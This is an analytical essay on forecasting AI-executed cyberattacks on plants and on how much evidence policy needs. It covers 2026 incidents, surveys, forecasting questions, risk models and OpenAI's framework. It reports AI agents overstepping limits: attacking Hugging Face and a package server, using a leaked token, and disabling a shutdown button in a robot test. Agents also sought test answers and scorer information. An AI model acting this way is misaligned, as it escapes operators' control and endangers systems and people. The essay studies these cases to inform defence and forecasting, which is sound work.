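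OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and workplace tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for Sol in 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Both sets of results could be right, because one model may behave better than another in office work but worse in a hacking scenario. The office results are more relevant to a utility that wants an agent to write reports, but OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

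### Did any agent reach a plant?

As of early December 2026, no published account of these cases reports that an agent reached operational technology or changed a physical process. The known targets were a company that hosts AI models, software projects, a company database, a web application and a government statistics portal. Anthropic hasn't named the three organisations in its account, so outsiders can't check what they do, but the systems it describes are all ordinary IT.

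The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" that took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The article doesn't say whether a person or an AI started the hack, and the services it took down were not industrial systems.

One argument that such attacks will spread to plants is that agents have already crossed boundaries on live systems, sometimes for days, because it seemed to help with an assigned goal, and agents on a water company's network will also have goals and boundaries. Agents are also getting better at breaking through defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had told the models to attack, so the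 result is evidence only of capability, but it suggests that an agent that decided to cross from one network to another might succeed.

The most serious objection is that nearly all these agents were already hacking. An agent told to break into one computer strays less from its task by breaking into another than an agent told to do bookkeeping would by breaking into any computer. Hacking tests also reward persistence and unusual routes.

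Two incidents from May weaken this objection. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to get internet access by attacking the package server. Five days later, another agent couldn't find a protein database file it needed, so it looked for the file using a Hugging Face login token that somebody had accidentally made public. As OpenAI describes them, neither task had anything to do with hacking. Both agents were stuck, like most of the agents on the July message board. These incidents were minor and happened in training, but a plant owner can learn more from them than from the much larger attack on Hugging Face.

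Another objection is that the testers had removed safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says that its production systems would have detected it. If so, an ordinary customer's agent would be less likely to complete such an attack. But these safeguards act on attempts, so their absence doesn't explain why the model made one. The objection therefore weakens forecasts of successful attacks more than claims about models' propensity to attempt them. It also doesn't apply to companies that run downloadable models without such safeguards.

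The agents also had no reason to interfere with machinery. They went where they expected to find test answers, passwords or information about the scorer, and a pump controller has none of these. An agent working in a plant might have a reason. For example, if its job were to cut electricity use and a locked setting prevented this, changing the setting would help it finish. The closest experiment is Palisade's test with a robot dog, in which the model sometimes disabled a shutdown button and continued its patrol. Claude's discovery of the industrial gateway at Monterrey is less relevant, because a person had ordered that intrusion.

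The 2026 cases therefore support a forecast that agents already working in plants will sometimes overstep their permissions, but they give much less support to a forecast that agents elsewhere will seek out plants and sabotage them. Agents could also do damage unintentionally, because scanning industrial equipment can make it fail, as Assante and Lee warned. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets that nobody had chosen. If those targets had included controllers reachable from the internet, the scan might have disrupted one.

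### Anecdotes, controls and loaded words

A year before these incidents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, criticised how people study AI misbehaviour. It compares research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or she might have been naming two things she could see. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied his teachers or followed their prompts.

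Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI research has repeated several of these mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often omitting control conditions, and describing behaviour in words that assume human motives. They mainly discussed laboratory studies, but their criticism also applies to much of the evidence from 2026. Anthropic compared how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real, but conceded that the comparison was not controlled. OpenAI describes the agents as a "swarm" that "set their sights on" its internal networks. At least one agent used the word "swarm" itself, but that doesn't show that it shared a purpose with the others. A plainer description would be that agents read each other's notes and acted on many of them.

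One reply is that a single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. The Hugging Face attack also left far better records than Washoe did, including more than 70,000 messages and files. METR counted the agents that joined in rather than relying only on the most vivid transcripts. The harm also doesn't depend on whether the attackers "wanted" anything, since Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in either way.

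Anecdotes can also justify practical action, because rare and serious failures usually come to light one at a time, and people who wait for a reliable failure rate may wait until after the disaster. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in an article for Planned Obsolescence and thinks it might be the last one. That is a good reason to improve sandboxes now, but forecasters can't infer from it how often agents will attack or under what conditions.

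Summerfield and colleagues are right on that question. AISI's Astra test meets part of their criticism, since it counted outcomes, covered three models and used a second version of the instructions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Such investigations could suggest causes, but researchers would still need experiments to confirm them.

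### An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

A useful experiment would give agents ordinary work at a simulated water company, such as writing a report on how much electricity each pump uses. The agents would have permission to read the company's files but not to control any equipment. The office network would have a weakly protected route to a simulated plant run by real controllers, as in PLCBench, and nobody would mention attacking anything.

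In some runs, the figures for one pump would be missing, and the agent could fill the gap by getting into the controller and starting the pump. It could also finish honestly by reporting that the figures were missing. Researchers would assign runs at random to the following conditions:

| Condition | What frequent interference with the plant would suggest |
|---|---|
| All the figures are available | Agents interfere even when they have no need to |
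| Figures are missing, and starting the pump would supply them | Agents interfere when it helps them finish |
| Figures are missing, but starting the pump wouldn't help | Agents that are stuck try things at random, or have some other aim |
| Starting the pump would help, but the instructions forbid it | Clear rules aren't enough |
| An office database replaces the plant, and altering it would help | Agents cross boundaries in general, so researchers should compare this rate with the rate for the pump |
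| The agent has a hacking task on the same network | The 2026 cases may depend on the kind of task, if the rate is much higher here than in the other conditions |

The researchers would decide in advance what counts as an attempt to get in, a changed value or a physical effect, and would take the results from network records and the simulated process. Each agent would need its own copy of the environment, so that one agent's notes couldn't influence the next. They would run every condition with and without the usual safeguards, to separate the agents' tendency to attack from the safeguards' ability to stop them. They would also report how many agents wrote that they suspected a test, and whether those agents behaved differently.

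If the true rates in two conditions were 2% and 10%, about 140 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ruling out rare behaviour takes many more runs. If no agent interfered in 3,000 runs, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate in those conditions was below about 0.1%. A company whose agents got stuck on 1,000 such tasks a year could still expect up to one attempt a year.

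## Forecasts, expert surveys and risk models

An experiment can estimate how often agents misbehave in one setting, but a utility or a government usually wants to know how likely an attack is next year or in the next five years. Forecasters have tried to estimate this by extending trends in AI capability, polling experts, pooling guesses from forecasting websites, and building models that multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. Extending a trend assumes that growth will continue and that the capability being measured matters for an attack on a plant. Polls assume that people can turn scattered evidence into a sensible probability, and a model leaves out any route to harm that its builders did not list.

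### Extending a trend

AISI measures how fast AI is improving at hacking with a "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In May AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

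A forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. If task length starts at 16 minutes, after two years it reaches about two hours with a doubling time of eight months, and about nine hours with one of 4.7 months. Both forecasts would have been too slow, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, a result AISI reported about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

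AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction". The data for its upper end come from only those six long tasks, and few humans have been timed on them. AISI also limits how much text a model can use per task, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Forecasts from such trends can therefore be wrong by half a year or more, even about benchmark scores.

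The length of the cyber tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to whether it can cause physical effects. AISI's tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation in self-contained exercises that involve no physical equipment. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, yet Epoch AI notes that every model except Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range.

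Some physical attacks are very short. The intruders who overflowed a tank in Muleshoe guessed a password and used a control screen, which probably took a few minutes once they had found the screen. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon would have covered that, so short time horizons can't explain why AI agents aren't regularly overflowing tanks. At a well-protected plant, longer horizons should help an attacker get further into the network, but they don't make a slow physical process respond faster.

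### Asking experts

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm at 21%. MIT Sloan reports that their estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

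The 21% figure covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, so it can't be used as a forecast of attacks on power grids or waterworks. The study also counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died, whereas Axios opens by describing harm "that could kill millions".

The method may have pushed the numbers up. According to MIT FutureTech, the group's website for the data, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. Someone with no idea who split the points equally would give 20 to the worst level, close to the reported 21%, though this may be a coincidence. The published figures are also means, as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states, so a few extreme answers can change them a lot. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is about 11%.

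The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Few of the experts probably believe the chance is that high. The categories overlap heavily, so adding up their probabilities overstates the total risk. People may also overestimate risks when they consider one frightening category at a time.

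In a second survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting contests) and 35% for the public. The experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031.

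The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Any event with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would also count in the second survey, which covers every AI cause, so the second survey's probability should be higher, but it is lower than the MIT figure for a single category. The MIT study also counted intangible harms, and the surveys used different experts, but the use of means and the 100-point format probably explain part of the gap.

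Panel members most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Those errors would be accidents, so the 62% isn't a forecast of attacks either.

### Forecasting platforms

On forecasting platforms, people give probabilities for questions with fixed rules and deadlines. The closest match to the claims in this debate is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as No.

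The question required little AI involvement. A phishing email written by a chatbot would have been enough if a credible report called the attack "AI-assisted" or something similar, and a two-hour outage counted as disruption. Nothing qualified, which is modest evidence against the more alarmist warnings of late 2025, but the rules excluded criminals without state ties and countries outside the G20, such as Poland.

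Forecasters can grade such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The RAND forecast of 4% scored 0.04² = 0.0016, which is nearly perfect. If the attack had happened, it would have scored 0.96² ≈ 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One good score is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters average scores over many questions.

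Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked similar questions. *Will an attack on the US electric grid cause a significant power* (2017) and *Will an attack on the electrical grid cause an extended power outage* were about the American grid. Two users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025.

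| Question | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant American outage from a grid attack by end of 2018 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Extended outage in a major American city from a grid attack | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| $1 billion AI infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 0.5% | No | 0.000025 |
| State-backed, AI-enabled disruption before July 2026 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |

Four questions about rare events provide little evidence of forecasting accuracy, even though the scores look excellent. If the questions were independent and the forecasts were right, the chance that all four would resolve No was about 86%. If the true probabilities were three times as high, that chance was still about 63%.

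A fifth question could worsen the forecasting record. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024) covered an attack on energy or transport in a NATO country with "kinetic" effects, which included damaged equipment. It closed on 1 January 2026 with a forecast of 4%. Three days earlier, attackers had damaged devices at Polish wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heat and power plant. The European Union and Britain later blamed Russia's FSB, so there is a strong case for resolving the question as Yes.

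In early February, the platform had not yet ruled on the question, and the turbine stoppage was not yet public. If the answer is Yes, the average score over the five questions becomes 0.19. A forecaster who said 20% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.16.

Even when a forecasting question is detailed, people can disagree about which events count. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site pointed to a US indictment over two earlier attacks that caused physical damage. One hit water utilities before the question opened, and the other hit a meat-processing plant in Los Angeles, which is not an energy or transport facility.

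Some forecasting questions are less relevant than they look. Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack "targeting AI systems" would cause a significant American blackout before 2028, but in that question AI is the target rather than the attacker. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) shows 19%, based on forecasts from only three people.

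### Building a risk model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, including one for disrupting infrastructure. The project came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks. Each model calculates the expected damage per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

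The team first estimated these four factors for a world with little or no AI. Experts then judged how each would change if AI reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible damages.

AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained the increase across them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Laboratory tests of AI agents measure success rates, the part of the model on which experts already agree most.

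Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one risk model. To produce estimates at scale, the team used language models to simulate experts, and these tended to predict less risk than the humans did. The choice of benchmarks is also outdated. Epoch AI says Mythos Preview essentially reaches the maximum score on Cybench, so a risk model tied to that benchmark can't reflect further progress.

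The main advantage of such a model is that it shows where people disagree. Two experts who both say the risk is high may find that one expects many more attackers and the other expects more damage from each attack. They can then look for evidence on those points.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. It describes this as four orders of magnitude more disruption than any past cyberattack on a grid. A rough check supports that. If all 225,000 customers cut off in the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine had lost power for three hours, the total would be about 0.7 million customer-hours, while 100 million people without power for a week is about 17 billion person-hours.

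GovAI found that the main constraint on attackers is the ability to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step. An AI that can run a large operation would therefore do more to make such a blackout possible than an AI that writes better exploits. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier.

Other writers argue for a danger without estimating its probability. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous AI cyber-weapons create a "credible pathway" to catastrophe. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, describes a state that has broken into food or water systems and accidentally causes an outage when it loses control of an AI agent. A plausible scenario can reveal a danger that a model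 has left out. But a credible pathway can still be very unlikely, and when the details are vivid, people tend to forget that each is another thing that has to happen.

### Multiplying the steps

A simple decomposition shows how these calculations work and how they go wrong. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an AI agent has a 30% chance of getting into a company's office network. From there it has a 30% chance of reaching the OT network, then a 50% chance of altering the process, then a 50% chance of sustaining the effect:

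0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225, or 2.25% per attempt

If attackers have a 2.25% chance of success on each attempt, their chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9775¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If someone uses the same agent against 100 plants with similar equipment, its method may work at many of them or at none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method is sound, in which case each attempt succeeds 22.5% of the time, and a 90% chance that it never works. The average success rate is still 2.25% per attempt, and the expected number of successes is still 2.25. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 10%, compared with about 90% if the attempts were independent, and a campaign with a sound method hits an average of 22.5 plants. Attempts are also linked because defenders may block the method everywhere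 after the first success.

The steps within one attempt also depend on each other. The percentage for each step has to be the success rate among agents that have already passed the earlier steps. These agents will tend to be more capable or to face weaker defences, so multiplying the success rates of all agents at each step would give too low a result.

Filling in a forecast's percentages by multiplying success rates from different published tests can produce a number with no clear meaning. For example, multiplying Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on Cooling Tower by the 31% success rate in PLCBench gives about 9%, but the two tests used different models and budgets. Cooling Tower also already includes operational technology, so the calculation may count some obstacles twice.

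The attack route a model assumes can affect the result more than any of the percentages. If a controller is on the open internet, the attacker can skip the first two steps, and the probability in the example becomes 25% per attempt. If the attacker only wants to stop the controller, the last step may also be unnecessary. Adding steps makes any attack look less likely, so a fair model has to include the routes that skip some of them.

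Small errors also build up. If every percentage could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the 2.25% could range from about 0.4% to 11%. The calculation is most useful for finding which estimate matters most and for checking whether a forecaster's overall number is consistent with their beliefs about the steps.

### Decades of warnings

Warnings about attacks on infrastructure are much older than AI agents. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced American uses of that phrase from 1991 to 2016. Throughout that period, it mostly meant a cyberattack with catastrophic physical effects on infrastructure. The warnings came mainly from government officials, who often lacked evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and journalists repeated them uncritically.

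Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, has warned of major cyberattacks since at least 2012, as Lawson and Middleton note in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019). In February 2026 he told Axios that AI could help adversaries cause blackouts faster. He may be right this time, but given his record, forecasters have little reason to change their estimates much on his word alone.

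Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, called this pattern threat inflation, meaning stirring up concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They compared it with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. In one of their examples, a commission convened by CSIS stressed in its report that outsiders probed American defence computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins said that probing a network is like trying a doorknob and isn't an attack. They also described companies that would profit from the fear.

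*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's CITP, compared constant probing of computer networks to having a doorknob rattled thousands of times a day, which it took as a sign of a bad neighbourhood. It agreed that contractors had a financial motive, but pointed out that researchers had worried about the problem long before contractors got involved. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the threat because somebody profits from it. But the frequency of probes doesn't help much in estimating the probability of a disaster, because probes are common in years with and without one.

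Exaggeration can also do harm. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* argues that stories of social collapse are unrealistic and encourage centralised, militarised policies. In their 2019 article, Lawson and Middleton add that the focus on infrastructure distracted the United States from other threats, such as Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

One defence of warnings that don't come true is that they led people to prepare. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Western observers expected a cyber "kill strike" that would black out the country. Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) says this never happened, partly because Ukrainian and NATO defences were good enough to withstand most of the attacks. But it also blames poor Russian coordination, which the warnings did not cause. The defence is convincing when investigators can point to attempts that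 failed because of specific precautions. Without such evidence, a forecaster could excuse any failed prediction this way.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability of an event that has not yet been observed. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. No cyberattack caused a catastrophe of this kind in the United States in the 35 years since 1991, so the bound is about 9% a year. The record therefore refutes the view that a catastrophe was imminent every year, but a forecast of 5% a year could easily have been right, because at that rate 35 years would pass without a catastrophe about 17% of the time.

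The record of AI-executed attacks is much shorter. It starts in September 2025, when Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 group, and by early December 2026 it included no publicly confirmed attack with a physical effect. Zero events in 1.25 years gives an upper bound of 2.4 a year. If investigators would have recognised only half of such attacks, the bound doubles to 4.8. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore compatible with several attacks a year, although it doesn't suggest that there are any.

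The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. If AI makes attacks much easier, the quiet decades are weaker evidence about the coming years. The size of this effect depends on whether potential attackers lacked skill or motive.

### Turning a warning into a question

In February 2026 Axios reported that officials and security executives feared an AI-enabled cyberattack "as soon as this year", although few knew what it would look like. Nobody can score that prediction. On a loose reading it had already come true, since spies had used Claude in 2025, and on a strict reading it would need a disaster. A version that forecasters could use might be:

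*Will an AI-executed cyberattack that starts in 2027 interrupt public water, electricity or heating for at least 1,000 customers for at least two hours?*

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| AI's role | Provider logs or recovered transcripts show that an agent chose and performed most of the steps, including the command that changed the process. A person may have set the goal. Press descriptions don't count. |
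| Effect | The interruption follows from commands to a control or safety system. Precautionary shutdowns don't count. |
| Date | The attack and the interruption both begin in 2027, and the finding is public by the end of 2028. |
| Deciding source | The national cybersecurity agency of the country where it happened. If it publishes no such finding in time, the answer is No. |

The extra year allows for slow investigations. CERT Polska published its account of the second Polish plant almost eight months after the attack.

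The drawback of strict rules is that an attack nobody can prove will count as No. A forecaster who sees a 6% chance of such an attack, and a 50% chance that the agency would confirm it in time if it happened, should answer 3%. It helps to ask a second question about the same effect, without the rule about AI. If the second question resolves Yes and the first resolves No, forecasters will know that an attack happened and that only the evidence about AI is unresolved.

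### What should change the forecast

Most of the evidence that would change a forecast of AI-executed attacks will arrive before any disaster does. Forecasters can decide in advance what they will treat as important:

| Early indicator | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of real intrusions | Logs show an agent changing a live value at a plant | Good logs from several physical attacks show people or ordinary scripts doing the work |
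| Tests with active defenders and slow processes | An agent gets from the office network to a sustained physical effect | The newest models keep failing with large budgets |
| Size of operations | A small group uses agents to attack dozens of differently equipped plants at once | Agents still need a skilled person for each plant |
| Access to capable models | Freely downloadable models match the best results on industrial tests | The gap between them and the best models widens |
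| Exposed controllers | The number reachable from the internet grows | Owners disconnect them or replace default passwords |

The first row deserves the most weight because it is closest to the event itself. The row on exposed controllers matters most for small waterworks, and the row on the size of operations matters most for a national blackout, given GovAI's finding about coordination. For AI-initiated attacks, the best early sign would be an agent interfering with control equipment during ordinary work unrelated to hacking.

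Some news should hardly change the forecast, such as another general warning from a former official or a higher score on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved.

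## How much evidence policy decisions need

A 2% chance of an attack next year can justify some precautions but not others, depending on how much money each precaution would waste if no attack came and how much damage an attack would do if nobody had prepared for it.

### The break-even rule

On average, a precaution pays for itself when it costs less per year than the losses it prevents. Those losses equal the yearly probability of an attack, multiplied by the damage and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution therefore breaks even at this probability:

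break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cost a utility $50 million and that a measure would halve the risk. If the measure costs $50,000 a year, it breaks even when the annual probability of an attack is 0.2% (50,000 ÷ 25 million). If it costs $5 million a year, it breaks even at 20%. A utility that puts the probability at 2% should buy the first and decline the second. Its experts might disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 5%, but both decisions would be the same at either figure.

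Waiting for better evidence can also cost a utility more than it saves. If a protective measure costs $500,000 a year and would prevent a $25 million loss in an attack, it breaks even when the annual probability of an attack is 2%. A utility that thinks the probability is 5% saves $500,000 for each year it waits, but gives up protection worth $1.25 million. Waiting makes sense only if the new evidence will arrive soon and has a good chance of lowering the forecast below 2%.

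The rule doesn't account for the risk of ruin, so a small utility that one attack would bankrupt should act even below the break-even point, for the same reason that people insure their houses. It also leaves open whose losses count. When a town has to boil its water, residents and businesses bear much of the loss, so an owner who counts only the repair bill will spend too little on precautions. This is the usual argument for making them compulsory.

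### Disconnecting controllers and restricting models

Taking a pump controller off the open internet blocks attacks over that connection, whether they come from a person, a script or an AI agent. The probability in the formula is therefore the chance of an attack from any of these sources, and people have already carried out such attacks with no known help from AI.

The July campaign gives a rough idea of a water system's chance of being attacked. It targeted about 100 of the roughly 50,000 American community water systems, or 0.2%. If one system in ten had an exposed controller, the rate among those was 2%. Suppose an attack costs a small town $200,000, and a private connection costs $1,000 a year and removes 80% of the risk. The connection breaks even if the annual chance of an attack is about 0.6%. Even if only a third of the targeted systems suffered real disruption, the rate would be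 about 0.7%, slightly above break-even. This calculation doesn't assume that AI adds any risk.

Experts told Sabin (2026) for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that AI mainly helps hackers exploit weaknesses that already exist. If they are right, AI strengthens the case for fixing those weaknesses, which a town can do without knowing which attackers use AI.

Restricting AI models can remove only the part of the risk that depends on those models. Suppose restrictions cost developers and their customers $2 billion a year and are meant to prevent a $100 billion blackout. If half the risk comes from attackers who need a leading model, and the restrictions stop 40% of them, they remove 20% of the risk and break even if the yearly probability of the blackout would otherwise be 10%. If only a tenth of the risk comes from such attackers, the break-even probability is 50%. The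 decision therefore depends on AI's share of the risk, which is very uncertain based on the public record.

The costs of safeguards are hard to estimate in dollars. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is about 20% of computing power. OpenAI also admits that its safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. Safeguards help less if attackers can switch to a downloadable model, which may be only months behind the frontier. A delay of a few months is still useful if plant owners use it to fix their systems.

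Some restrictions need much less proof than others. An AI company that blocks an account for guessing a water utility's passwords needs evidence only about that account. Keeping a whole model off the market is far more restrictive and needs stronger evidence. Releasing a model for anyone to download can't be undone, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for better evidence of safety than for a service it can later close.

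### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. AISI's negative result on Cooling Tower supports this worry because it was out of date within a month, which is less time than most laws take to pass.

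Governments make many separate decisions with very different break-even points, rather than the single choice between acting and waiting that the word "dilemma" suggests. For some of these decisions, such as disconnecting controllers, the evidence is already good enough. The dilemma is real mainly for expensive measures whose benefit depends on what AI can do.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Risks that are new or hard to measure will fail a high standard of proof even when they are serious. They also point out that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

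Casper and colleagues chose precedents that favour their conclusion, because the early warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were right. Someone who instead chose the warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which began in 1991, could conclude that officials take alarming claims too seriously. An industry's motive for demanding proof also doesn't show whether the proof exists. But they call evidence irreplaceable, and their first demand is for rules that help people identify and study risks, which would waste relatively little if the danger turned out to be small. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain and the United States, could do more to meet them.

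Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues developed a similar idea in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025). They want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it, for example by making companies' safety practices more transparent and protecting outside researchers who test models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which several of the same people wrote for California's governor, also recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents.

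This approach suits industrial attacks particularly well, because AI companies and victims hold most of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. The main objection is that collecting evidence can become an excuse to postpone harder decisions, and reports of small incidents may reveal little about a first catastrophe. Governments could reduce the risk of delay by announcing in advance which findings would trigger which measures. AI developers already use capability thresholds in a similar way.

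### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities would make the company add safeguards or stop development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

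At least one developer's framework names industrial targets, warning that such a model could lead to catastrophe through "hacking military or industrial systems". That warning explains the danger, but neither condition requires the model to change a physical process.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary user's permissions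 to full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence that Astra can break well-protected software. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of opinion, and the framework allows OpenAI to rely on "holistic judgment". The announcement mentions no industrial controller or simulated plant, so the Critical label is not proof that Astra can disrupt a waterworks, although the same skills could help it get into a utility's network.

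OpenAI could close part of this gap by adding a hardware-in-the-loop test such as PLCBench. Under OpenAI's own criteria, evaluations should closely track the potential for severe harm, and exploiting a browser is very different from making a tank overflow. A reassuring result on such a test would still need careful interpretation, because OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that its evaluations show only a lower bound on what a model can do.

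There is a good argument for setting the threshold before any physical effect, since proof of physical harm may arrive too late. The framework says that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. OpenAI acted on that principle on 7 August, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of preliminary tests, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. A pause of a few weeks does little harm compared with what the framework is meant to prevent, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

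That definition also limits what the framework covers. No cyberattack on a physical system has come close to causing such losses. OpenAI says its safeguards address smaller harms too, but the thresholds are not designed to identify when a model could shut down a town's pumps.

The framework defined the Critical threshold more clearly than the response to it. It required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticized the company for not having worked out that response and for saying too little about how sure it needed to be. In August, OpenAI was still working out the response while the model was already in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.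 OpenAI held back some large training runs, the last of them until 28 August, but continued smaller work under stricter controls. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level.

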